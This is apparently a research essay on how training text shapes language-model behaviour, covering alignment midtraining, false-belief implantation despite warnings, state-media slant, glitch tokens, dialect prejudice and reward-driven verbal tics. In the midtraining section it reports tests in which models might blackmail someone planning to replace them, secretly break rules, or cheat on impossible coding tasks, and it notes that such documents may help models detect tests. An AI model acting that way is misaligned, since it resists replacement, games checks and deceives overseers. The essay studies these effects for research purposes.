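Multiple-choice questions are very different from what people ask of AI systems, and models of 6.9 billion parameters were too weak for more realistic tests. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, Tomek Korbak and eight colleagues started with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, that had completed ordinary pretraining. One copy received 230,000 of the aligned synthetic documents, about 340 million tokens. Another received the same amount of misaligned documents, and a third skipped this stage.

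All three copies then learned to reason, first from examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct answers. The tasks were mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training because it might have hidden or exaggerated the effect of the documents.

On the multiple-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the copy trained on aligned documents did best of the three and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller on the textbook questions. The differences between the copies were also smaller than in the original experiment, and all three gave far more aligned answers than the smaller models had.

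The pattern did not hold in conversation. The researchers used seven tests, including compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, deception in conversations adapted from real ChatGPT use, and a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone who plans to replace it. On five of them, training on the aligned and misaligned documents led to similar results. Training on the aligned documents gave better results on blackmail, a behaviour that Anthropic has proposed explaining by what is in the training data. Training on the misaligned documents gave better results on a set of dilemmas about human well-being.

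Both copies trained on documents about alignment did at least as well as the third copy on every test. OpenAI's researchers suggest that the documents made the topic of alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of what the AI in them did. They also say that such documents may make a model better at detecting tests. A fourth copy trained on 340 million tokens about an unrelated topic, such as gardening, would have helped to show whether the topic mattered or only the extra training did.

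In the last set of tests, the models acted as agents and had chances to break rules secretly or cheat on coding problems that were impossible to solve honestly. Individual results varied, but on average the three copies did not differ significantly.

### Comparing the two experiments

| | *Alignment Pretraining* | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
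| When the documents came | Throughout, in midtraining, or just after it | Between pretraining and post-training |
| Amount of synthetic text | About 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or 500 million late | About 340 million tokens |
| Other text in the same stage | Yes | None |
| Test of filtered web text | Yes | No |
| Post-training | Example conversations and answer pairs, some about safety | Examples and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, none about safety |
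| Tests | Two-answer questions | The same questions, conversations and agent tasks |
| Effect of the documents | Large, and smaller after post-training | Small on the questions, inconsistent or absent elsewhere |

The two teams' results mostly agree on the questions they both used. They disagree about how far the effect extends, which only OpenAI measured. OpenAI's result doesn't refute *Alignment Pretraining*, but it leaves much less reason to assume that a change in multiple-choice answers will carry over to how a model behaves when it carries out tasks.

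The number of documents probably doesn't explain the difference, because 500 million tokens were enough for a large effect on the small models. Model size might explain it, since 340 million tokens are a smaller part of what a larger model has learned. The kind of post-training could also matter, as could the reasoning that OpenAI's models did before they answered. The two experiments differ in all these ways, so comparing them can't show which difference was responsible.

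OpenAI's experiment also leaves part of the hypothesis untested, because all three copies had already learned from ordinary web text, which includes stories and warnings about AI. The experiment shows that adding similar material late in training made little difference to behaviour in realistic tests, but not how the model would have behaved if it had never seen such text. Testing that would take a filtered corpus, a large model and realistic tests, and neither team combined all three.

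### Does later training override the data?

OpenAI's results suggest that it often does. In the conversations and agent tasks, additional reinforcement learning changed the models' behaviour more than the documents had. It made the models more aligned on every conversation test except blackmail, even though the training tasks were mathematics, coding and reasoning questions.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, had already called pretraining a minority influence on alignment and argued that both phases of post-training matter much more. A commenter on its blog suggested, as a very unlikely exception, that pretraining might one day produce a model clever enough to avoid trying the behaviours that post-training would reward.

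Other work found that the text had a larger effect. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a Model Spec, a developer's written account of how its model should behave, and then on examples of aligned behaviour. Models trained on identical examples could generalise to different values, depending on which spec the documents had discussed. The method also substantially reduced misaligned behaviour by models acting as agents, the kind of behaviour that OpenAI's aligned documents had failed to change.

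A likely reason for the contrast is that the models in *Model Spec Midtraining* were trained on a few thousand good answers after the documents, while OpenAI's models received no examples of aligned behaviour afterwards. Those answers are compatible with many different principles, and documents that explain the principles can influence which one the model learns. The documents also differ in content, and one that explains the reasons for a rule teaches something different from a report that an AI once followed it.

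A follow-up with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, combined documents and example conversations in the same way. It found that the conversations instilled the traits effectively, even in situations unlike those in training. So later training has a strong effect when it addresses a behaviour directly, and earlier text has most influence over what the later examples don't address. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the safety examples were mostly about dangerous requests and toxic language. They left much about deception and power-seeking unaddressed, which may be why the documents' influence lasted.

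### Genre, stance and irony

*Alignment Pretraining* took its categories from AI safety. It sorted texts by whether they were about AI, and synthetic texts by whether the AI in them behaved well or badly. A linguist or literary scholar would also have made distinctions that a blocklist can't, separating novels, reports and jokes, and asking whether the narrator condemns the AI, admires it or leaves the judgement to the reader.

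The experiment does not show whether genre matters, because the team mixed the six forms of synthetic document together and did not measure their effects separately. The forms also may not have differed much. One film outline in the collection, which OpenAI reprints, begins with the statement that its AI monitor "preserves control through transparency". Few screenwriters would reveal the ending so early or describe it in the vocabulary of AI safety. A register analyst might well classify the outline with the research papers.

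*Alignment Pretraining* comes closest to testing fiction, in an experiment described in an appendix. The team rewrote 5,219 public domain stories to include a good AI. Huckleberry Finn, for example, gained a cheerful and loyal AI companion. The team also used 28,872 new stories about a virtuous being whose name was a symbol the model had never seen. Neither collection worked nearly as well as the usual synthetic documents. The stories about the virtuous being seemed to help when the prompt told the model that it was that being, but only compared with a model trained on unfiltered text. The models trained on the stories had learned from filtered text, which reduces misaligned answers by itself.

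The rewritten stories differed from the other documents in length, density, subject and closeness to the test, as well as in being fiction, so it would be wrong to conclude from them that fiction has little influence on models. They averaged about 170,000 tokens, the length of a long novel, and most of those tokens had nothing to do with the AI. Their settings were mostly low-stakes, while the test questions were about sabotage and escape.

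*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) describes an experiment in which Mayne and colleagues trained models on about 10,000 synthetic documents stating that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Strongly worded notes before and after each document warned that the story was entirely untrue. The models came to treat it as true anyway, an effect called Negation Neglect. In Penman's own tests, models trained on documents with such notes identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. The same models have no trouble with such a warning when it appears in a prompt.

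The narrator's stance also had little effect. Mayne and colleagues trained a model on examples of misbehaviour labelled as forbidden, and it adopted the behaviour almost as often as a model that saw the examples without the label. According to an Ars Technica report on the work, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the false beliefs also persisted when the documents appeared to come from an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. Specific corrections, such as naming the real winner, reduced belief only to 39.9% on average.

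*Believe It or Not* (2025) found that the source a document cited had little apparent effect on whether models believed it, though an archivist would expect it to matter. False documents were rewritten to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the models believed all three versions equally. Replacing technical language with everyday language did reduce belief on some tests, particularly one that presented the model with highly technical text. But Penman cites earlier work in which models learned to give more weight to sources that had proved reliable.

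These findings weaken the case for literary expertise. If a text affects a model in the same way whether or not it is fiction, and whether or not its narrator approves, then a crude count of misbehaving machines in the training data could predict the model's behaviour as well as a careful reading would, and it would hardly matter that the blocklist doesn't distinguish between genres.

But the experiments used short, concentrated training on documents that all repeat one claim, unlike pretraining. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *Negation Neglect* asked whether a novel in which Sheeran wins a medal would have the same effect if nobody online ever pointed out that the medal was invented. People do point this out for famous fiction. Reviews of *2001*, articles about its director and arguments over its ending all treat HAL 9000 as a character. A model could learn from those pages that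 HAL is fictional, even if it learns nothing from a label on the screenplay. A corpus linguist could measure how often pages like these mention each well-known fictional machine, and whether obscure stories lack such pages.

Penman's remedy also suggests that models can learn to distinguish fiction, though ordinary training seems to discard the distinction. The remedy is a small program that adjusts how each document changes a model during training. Penman first trained the program to imitate a copy of the model that had been told which documents were fictional. Models that then learned from new, unlabelled documents through the program identified the content as fictional about 91% of the time. A model that identifies a story as fiction may still imitate it, since it can recognise that HAL never existed and still predict that an AI will behave like HAL.

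None of these experiments tests irony, and none varies genre or stance while keeping an AI's actions the same. Such an experiment would be affordable, since a billion tokens of synthetic text for *Alignment Pretraining* cost about $500, and the paper's shortest late addition needed only one billion tokens of further training. Researchers could write each of a set of scenarios as a short story, a news report and a joke, all at the same length, with a narrator who either approves of the AI or condemns it. They could then test the trained models in conversations and agent tasks, as OpenAI did. If the jokes and condemnations had less effect than the straight reports, a developer would need readers, human or machine, who can tell them apart. If all the versions had the same effect, a search tool would be enough.

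## Tracing Chinese state media from newspapers to chatbot answers

In the experiments on stories about AI, researchers chose the text and then looked for an effect on the model. Waight and colleagues instead started from a finding of earlier studies, that chatbots answer political questions differently in different languages, and asked whether state control of newspapers was a cause. Outsiders can't remove articles from the training data of GPT-4 or Claude and retrain the model, so the team divided the path from newspaper to chatbot into steps and tested them in six studies.

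### The articles they started with

China's Publicity Department, the Communist Party office that oversees the media, writes scripts that newspapers print as news. In earlier work, members of the team searched about 10 million articles that party and commercial newspapers published from 2012 to 2022 and traced 530,694 of them to such scripts. For the new studies, they added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and carries officially approved news. They call the combined collection "state-coordinated media".

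The list of scripted articles comes from a prediction method, so it contains some errors. It also misses state influence that leaves no script, such as when an editor drops a critical story to avoid trouble. The team's counts of state influence are therefore probably too low.

### Searching a corpus for copied passages

The first study used CulturaX, a public corpus derived from Common Crawl with 189 million Chinese documents. The team compared the five-word sequences in each document with those in the state-coordinated articles, using a measure called cosine similarity. If no sequence occurs twice in the same text, the measure is

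similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in the article × sequences in the document)

A score of at least 0.2 counted as a match. To reach it, an article with 400 sequences and a web page with 900 would have to share at least 120. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs and judged whether one text was copied from the other or both were copied from a third. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 86% and the other in 95%.

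Over 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on which one was named. Documents about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Waight and colleagues point out that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1, but this compares passages copied anywhere on the web with pages from a single site. A fairer ratio is about 12 to 1, which the team found by searching for text copied from Wikipedia in the same way.

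Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company's site, a machinery manufacturer's site and a site for reading novels. A developer who blocked official websites would therefore keep most of this text. But most matching documents share only some passages with an article. The team thinks more matches come from standard official wording that has spread across the Chinese internet than from reprinted scripts.

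CulturaX's makers had cleaned it and removed duplicates, so this study shows that these routine steps don't eliminate state-coordinated text. It can't establish what OpenAI or Anthropic trained on.

### Completing official phrases

Models memorise a little of their training text, mostly passages that appear in it many times. The second study used this to look for state-coordinated media in the training data of five commercial models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet. It selected 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages, then gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared the model's continuation with the real one.

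The measure was the edit distance between the two endings (the number of characters to add, delete or replace to turn one into the other), divided by the length of the longer one. Anything below 0.4 counted as memorised. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, at least as high a rate as for the ordinary ones.

The threshold for counting a phrase as memorised is generous. One official phrase describes countries that want to develop faster while preserving their independence. A model's completion described countries that want to develop while preserving their distinctive culture, and this counted as memorised. With a stricter limit of 0.2, the models still completed about half as many phrases as under the original threshold.

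Official Chinese is full of set phrases, so a model might guess an ending it had never seen. To check this, the team collected the endings that followed each opening in a sample of 9.5 million web documents. About 44% of the ordinary openings had only one ending in the sample, compared with about 6% of the state-coordinated ones. The ordinary phrases included website notices, such as one saying that publishing an article does not mean endorsing it. The official phrases were therefore harder to guess, so predictability doesn't explain the result.

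A model could still have learned a slogan without seeing any scripted article. For a stricter test, the team chose 6,499 articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, and took three consecutive sentences at random from each. The five models together produced only 50 successful completions, covering 37 passages. At least four of the 50 are poor evidence, because the first half of the passage contained a photo caption that repeated most of the ending. But Claude Opus completed one passage, about the training of legal officials, without error, which is hard to explain unless the passage or a close copy was in the training data.

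### Training Llama on scripted news

A model can memorise a text without adopting its opinions. In the third study, the team gave Meta's Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese, additional pretraining on one of three collections:

- scripted newspaper articles
- other articles from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- random Chinese web pages of similar length, without any that resembled state-coordinated media

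The team saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 examples, up to 64,000, and used the same set of mostly English instructions to teach each copy to answer questions. It then asked 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer of the base model, which had received the instructions but no extra Chinese text. An unchanged model would score about 50%.

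The score was almost 80% after training on 6,400 scripted examples, which totaled at most 3.3 million tokens. All three collections raised the score, but scripted articles raised it most and random web pages least. The base model and the one trained on web pages both answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. The model trained on unscripted news answered that China's system is a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy. The order was different when the team asked whether local elections are fair, and the model trained on unscripted news gave the most critical answer of the four.

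The comparison with web pages rules out that any Chinese text would have had the same effect. The comparison with unscripted news makes it unlikely that the subjects of the articles caused the effect, though "local politics" is a broad category and scripted articles may concern different events. The score measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. The team got similar results when GPT-4o rated each answer separately and when the experiment was repeated with Llama 3.1 8B.

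In the reviews published with the paper, a reviewer for *Nature* objected that commercial models learn from huge and varied corpora, while this one was given little but propaganda. Waight and colleagues concede that they can't reproduce commercial training. They also note that text used late in training tends to have more influence, and that their model was trained on the scripted news after everything else except the instructions. The effect shrank when they translated the instructions into Chinese. Commercial developers presumably do some of their post-training in Chinese, so the Llama experiment probably exaggerates the effect on their models. The experiment shows that scripted news can change a model's answers, but not how much it changed GPT-4's.

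The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese, which the articles were written in, and was also large in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with it. It was weaker in Korean. If commercial models had learned from the same kind of text, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

### The same questions in two languages

The fourth study tested this prediction. It included the blind comparison of GPT-3.5's answers to Chinese and English prompts. Nine research assistants saw both answers in the same language, sometimes Chinese and sometimes English, so one answer in each pair was always a translation. They judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favorable 75.3% of the time for questions about China, but only 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries. GPT-3.5 was therefore not simply more positive about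 politics in Chinese.

The results behind that average varied by country, with answers about some countries more favourable in Chinese and answers about others more favourable in English. In a larger test, language models replaced the human judges and rated the Chinese-prompted answer about China more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Each company's larger model had the larger gap. There was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States, but several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese. This fits the team's explanation, because Chinese state media often defends friendly authoritarian governments.

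Researchers wrote all these questions, and many were blunt, such as whether a given leader is a dictator. The fifth study used questions from the public instead. The team took 822 prompts that mention Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer websites. All four models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese, so the effect doesn't depend on the researchers' wording.

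The team also looked at what Chinese-speaking WildChat users wanted when they raised Chinese politics. In a small hand-labelled sample, nearly half asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay or a work document. The slant can therefore reach people who read these texts but don't use a chatbot themselves.

### Thirty-seven countries

Something peculiar to China, or to Chinese, could still explain all these results. The sixth study covered 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. It used this restriction because one government can influence most of what people write in a language like Turkmen, but not in one like Spanish. The team asked four models about each country's leaders, institutions and political system, in both English and the national language. They then compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a yearly ranking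 by Reporters Without Borders.

The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour its government. In the countries with the freest press, such as Norway and Estonia, answers in the two languages were similar, or were more critical in the national language. The pattern was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, perhaps because the Claude models tend to avoid judging politicians.

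The team checked whether this result could be misleading. English-language text might be unusually critical of unfree countries, so the team repeated the comparison with Spanish and Chinese in place of English. The pattern held, except for Claude Sonnet when the comparison was with Chinese. Some languages might also produce more favorable answers in general, so the team asked about the United States and China in all 37 languages. These answers did not vary with press freedom in the same way, though answers in the languages of the least free countries were somewhat more favorable to China. Other measures of censorship and media freedom gave similar results.

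The result is still a correlation. Countries with a free press also tend to be richer and to have more independent writing of every kind online, and either could affect the answers. Amayuelas and colleagues found that cultural values did not predict how answers change with language, which makes cultural differences a less likely explanation.

Newer models had replaced all the ones in the paper by the time it appeared. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article on the political science website Good Authority, reports that the findings held when the researchers repeated their analyses with newer versions of ChatGPT and Claude and added DeepSeek and Grok. With GPT-5.5, the same relationship with press freedom appeared across 38 countries.

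### Other explanations

Waight and colleagues say that none of the six studies is decisive and that each has other possible explanations. They argue that state control of the media best explains all six. This is a reasonable way to argue when nobody can run the ideal experiment, but it requires the alternatives to fail for separate reasons.

The simplest alternative explanation is that, even without the Publicity Department, people who write in Chinese would like China more than people who write in English do. The Llama experiment is the best evidence that this is not the full explanation, because scripted news had a larger effect than ordinary Chinese web pages. But the web pages also made the answers more favourable, so ordinary sentiment may well account for part of the gap in commercial models, though nobody has measured how much.

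In a smaller study in the paper's supplement, the team asked three models at what age children should receive particular vaccine doses, using the main language of each of 59 countries. The models usually gave the American schedule. Where a country's schedule differed, they were more likely to give the national one when more of the language's speakers lived there. For GPT-4o, the estimated rate rose from 8% for a country with 60% of the speakers to almost 17% for one with 98%. These ages involve no sentiment or political slant, so the result supports the idea that an institution's text can influence a model's answers in that institution's language, though the effect is modest.

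The gap between languages could come from post-training rather than from newspapers. Developers train their assistants in values that are unlikely to favour authoritarian governments, and that training may work better in English. But every model in the Llama experiment had the same post-training, so it can't explain the differences there. It also struggles to explain the results from the 37 countries. Weak post-training may let a slant through, but it doesn't explain where the slant comes from. Estonian surely gets little attention in post-training, yet answers in Estonian do not favour Estonia's government.

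Post-training can also create a slant directly. The team found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of the prompts tested, in English as well as Chinese. DeepSeek's training data may differ too, but a slant that is just as strong in English looks more like a developer's decision than the influence of Chinese newspapers.

Translation could distort the results, because a Chinese word for "autocracy" may be harsher or milder than the English one, and a translated answer may sound blander than the original. But the questions about other countries used the same political terms and showed no overall gap, and the judges saw each kind of answer both in the original and in translation. Translation is therefore unlikely to explain the main result for China. It is harder to rule out for smaller languages, where GPT-4o did all the translating, although the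 team dropped languages that it translated poorly.

Two parts of the team's explanation remain untested. The state adds favourable text through its scripts and removes critical text through censorship, but the Llama experiment only added articles, so it did not test the effect of removing text. The team also did not check whether the slant is weaker on subjects the scripts mostly ignore, such as football, because all its questions about China were political.

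### Where the team needed specialists

Some steps in this work depended on knowledge of Chinese media, while others were routine for a machine learning team.

| Step | What it required |
|---|---|
| Tracing newspaper articles to government scripts | Research on how the Publicity Department directs newspapers |
| Choosing Xuexi Qiangguo as a second source | Familiarity with Chinese political media |
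| Searching CulturaX for copied passages | Standard tools for comparing text |
| Telling copied text from stock phrases | Fluent readers of Chinese |
| Testing memorisation and training Llama | Ordinary machine learning skills |
| Judging which answer favours China | Fluent Chinese and some knowledge of its politics, or a language model checked against such people |
| Comparing 37 countries | A public index and machine translation |

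The nine assistants who judged GPT-3.5's answers had grown up in China or taken substantial courses on its politics. The team relied on their judgement instead of a written definition of a favourable answer. Language models later did the same job with similar results, and correcting their judgements against a sample of human labels changed the results little. Like the audit of the Slovak web, this suggests that experts are more useful for checking such judgements than for making all of them.

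Machine learning researchers could discover the slant without help. The *Nature* reviewer pointed to three earlier studies that had found political differences between languages, but those studies hadn't identified a specific body of text as the source. The list of scripted articles supplied one. It also allowed the most informative comparison, between scripted and unscripted articles from the same newspapers. Sorting a corpus by topic and quality score wouldn't separate the two, because both would be classed as well-written political news.

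An engineer without the list could have looked up the name of China's state news agency, Xinhua, and shown that Chinese state media affects models, but would have had trouble showing that the government's own scripts have an additional effect. When Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX for text from Xinhua and state television, they found the same pattern as with the scripted articles, and more matches. Unscripted state news also made Llama's answers more favourable.

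Any developer with access to the identified scripted articles could search its corpus for copies and remove them or reduce their share. But the list of articles ends in 2022, and newer models also learn from what newspapers have printed since. Someone who knows how the scripts reach the newspapers will have to keep the list up to date.

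## Behaviours of released models explained from their data

Waight and colleagues already had a list of scripted articles to test as a source. More often, someone notices odd behaviour in a released model and has to trace it back to the data. People tend to find a plausible source quickly, but in most of the well-known cases nobody has shown that the behaviour came from it.

### Reddit usernames that GPT-3 could not repeat

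In January 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found a group of strings that made OpenAI's models behave erratically, and described them in *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation*. A model asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp" or another of the strings might give a different word, evade the request or insult the user. GPT-3 sometimes responded to "ForgeModLoader" by introducing itself as Steve.

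People now call these strings glitch tokens. A model reads text as tokens, and a separate program, the tokenizer, fixes in advance which strings get their own token. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. "SolidGoldMagikarp" ended up as one token, so it must have been common in OpenAI's sample.

Readers of the post soon found an explanation in r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards, one number per comment. SolidGoldMagikarp is a member, and the most active members have posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times. In *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, Willison notes that GPT-4 misread "davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL". That token may come from the username of the forum's leading counter, davidjl123, who has 163,477 posts.

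The usual explanation is that OpenAI built the tokenizer from text that included the forum, then trained the models on text that mostly didn't, perhaps because a filter dropped comments that contained only a number. The models therefore had a token for the name but almost no training examples that contained it. A corpus linguist would say that the name was frequent but poorly dispersed, since nearly all its occurrences came from that one forum.

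OpenAI has not published the tokenizer's sample, so outsiders can't check this directly. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, checked the mechanism on open models. Training adjusts a list of numbers for each token, and a token that rarely appears keeps values that identify it as rare. In OLMo, whose training data is public, these values closely followed how often each token occurred in the data.

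Land and Bartolo's comparison of two models with the same tokenizer is even more persuasive. GPT-NeoX and its tokenizer were both trained on The Pile, and only 10 of the 993 suspicious tokens tested in that model were under-trained. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but was trained on a different corpus, and it had 178 under-trained tokens. The problem also persisted in models released after the famous username tokens, since the same test found 462 under-trained tokens in Meta's Llama 3 70B.

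Missing text doesn't explain every glitch token, though. *A new class of glitch tokens* reports only 13 examples of the token "practition" in a public reconstruction of GPT-2's corpus. The tokenizer had created it as a step towards "practitioner" and then hardly ever used it, which can explain its rarity without any filtering. The paper expresses doubt that developers left most glitch tokens out of the training text. GPT-3's association of "ForgeModLoader" with the name Steve also suggests that they didn't. The string comes from log files of the game Minecraft, whose default character is called Steve, so GPT-3 had probably seen it in text about Minecraft at least a few times.

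A follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, traces most of the other strings. They include code from an online dress shop and vocabulary from a Japanese mobile game, some of it from a promotion for an ice cream chain. A string of question marks and hyphens has never been explained. Many of the people who solved these puzzles had corpus expertise that didn't come from linguistics or archives. They were gamers and Reddit users who recognised the names.

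### A phrase with two possible origins

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase that appears in about two dozen scientific papers. Retraction Watch (2025), a website that follows misconduct in scientific publishing, reports that a Russian chemist noticed it in 2022 in a paper that the publisher later retracted. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, suggested that the phrase came from a 1959 article in which "vegetative" appears in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. A program that read straight across the page would have joined them.

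Readers of the story proposed that the phrase was instead a mistranslation from Farsi. Many of the papers have Iranian authors, and the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Scanning electron microscopy is a common technique. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, accept both explanations. They attribute the phrase's origin to errors in digitising two papers from the 1950s, and its return to mistranslations in papers from 2017 and 2019.

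Snoswell and colleagues then gave language models passages from the original papers to continue, to test whether the models had learned the nonsense phrase. GPT-3 consistently produced it, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it. The researchers compared what developers have disclosed about these models' training data and named Common Crawl as the most likely source.

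They don't report finding the phrase in the text that GPT-3 learned from. GPT-3 is also more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and larger models memorise more, so the difference between them may not come from the corpus. The test also doesn't show that chatbots wrote the later papers. A commenter at Retraction Watch found the phrase in the online abstract of a 2020 paper, before most researchers used such tools, and a translator can misread a dot without using a language model.

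The two origins need different fixes. Software that recognises columns would prevent the first error in every scanned journal, but someone who reads Farsi has to notice the second. Fluent readers can also accept the phrase. Elsevier, which published one of the papers, at first defended it as shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". A quality filter would probably have accepted it too.

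### Prejudice against African American English

Prejudice is harder to find by searching than a username or a nonsense phrase, especially in a model post-trained to avoid offensive statements. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, borrowed the matched-guise method from sociolinguistics. In this method, listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character.

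Hofmann's team used written text and asked models for the judgement. One version of a tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". The other begins "I am so happy". The model then completes a sentence such as "a person who says this tends to be". For an adjective x, the association with the dialect is the average, over all pairs of texts, of

log [ P(x | African American English version) / P(x | standard version) ]

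A positive score means that the dialect alone makes the adjective more likely. The prompts never mention race.

The team used 2,019 tweets with standard translations, and unpaired tweets in each dialect, to test 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives came from surveys that have recorded Americans' racial stereotypes since 1933. GPT-2 and two other early models linked the dialect most strongly to adjectives that included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Overall, the models' associations were more negative than any the surveys had found in people. But when the researchers asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only favourable adjectives, such as "brilliant".

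The prejudice also affected decisions. In imaginary trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the words were in African American English and 62.1% when they were in standard English. For a defendant guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text showed that a general bias against non-standard writing couldn't explain the results. A single feature, such as "finna" for "about to", was enough to trigger the stereotypes.

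Hofmann and colleagues attribute the prejudice to web text such as "mock Ebonics", in which writers parody the dialect. They argue that developers know to look for open racism, so filters and human feedback remove it but leave covert racism in place. Their comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 fits this account. Human feedback made the open stereotypes more favourable but did not significantly change the covert ones, so the covert prejudice was there before post-training.

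But the team did not search a corpus for parodies or train a model without them. Filters may have contributed too. T5, one of the models in the study, was trained on C4, which had been filtered with a word list that removed many pages in the dialect. T5 might therefore have learned the dialect disproportionately from people quoting or mocking it. A corpus linguist could test this with little work by listing every "finna" in C4 and counting how many come from ordinary speakers, song lyrics and parodists.

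The prejudice has persisted in later models. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits on a scale from 1 to 5. Given one tweet at a time, the models rated the standard version better on nearly every trait, mostly by a small or moderate margin. The gap was widest for articulateness and sophistication and close to zero for determination. It usually grew when the models were given both versions together, much as an employer might compare applicants, and for DeepSeek-V3 it grew by about half on average.

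Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect in a side-by-side comparison tended to make the ratings more unequal, which they present as contradicting the earlier work. The two results may be compatible, because Hofmann's team named a racial group, and developers probably train their models to describe racial groups favourably but don't do the same for dialects. Teaching Llama to give both versions the same score narrowed the gap for some traits and widened it for others. All three models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

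### How OpenAI traced the goblins

In all these cases, outsiders had to guess what was in the training data, whereas OpenAI's staff could look at theirs. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) recounts that after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company began to check the model's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words. In ChatGPT's answers, "goblin" had become 175% more frequent since the launch and "gremlin" 52%.

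That seemed harmless until GPT-5.4 produced many more of them. The staff then compared answers by the personality that users had chosen for ChatGPT. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Those figures imply that Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest. This is in effect a keyness comparison, with a Log Ratio of 6.3. If goblins had simply become popular on the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly across the personalities.

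The instructions for the Nerdy personality called for playful language, which explained part of the difference. To find the rest, the team took answers that the model had produced during reinforcement learning and, within the same task, compared the scores of those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with those that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. That reward was applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the instructions.

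This evidence is much stronger than a resemblance between a text and an answer, because it holds the task constant and follows the change during training. It lacks a comparison with a second model trained in the same way without the reward. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. Although GPT-5.5 was never released with that personality, it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, so OpenAI instructed it to avoid them in coding work.

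The corpus may still have contributed. A reward for nerdiness depends on a judgement of what sounds nerdy. If a language model made that judgement, it had probably learned from web text that people who describe themselves as nerds like fantasy games, which are full of goblins. OpenAI's comparison rules out a general fashion as the cause, but it doesn't explain why the reward was higher for goblins than for, say, wizards.

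### When models write the training text

OpenAI thinks that the goblins spread through a loop. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Developers then reuse some of its answers as post-training examples, and the next model learns the habit from them. A search of GPT-5.5's examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins.

A simplified calculation shows when such a loop gets out of hand. Let h be the rate at which people use a word, m the share of the examples that a model wrote, and a the factor by which rewards and selection raise the word's rate in each round. Then

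next rate = m × a × current rate + (1 − m) × h

Suppose the rewards triple the rate (a = 3). If models write 20% of the examples, m × a is 0.6 and the rate settles at twice the human rate. If they write 40%, m × a is 1.2 and the rate grows with every round until something else stops it. A small bias in a reward can therefore go unnoticed until models write a larger share of the examples.

A model writes this training text for a scoring program, so a useful provenance record would give the model, its instructions, and the reward that selected the answer. Developers can keep such records far more easily than they can find out who wrote a web page, because they produce the text themselves. OpenAI could make its first comparison only because somebody had recorded which personality each response came from.

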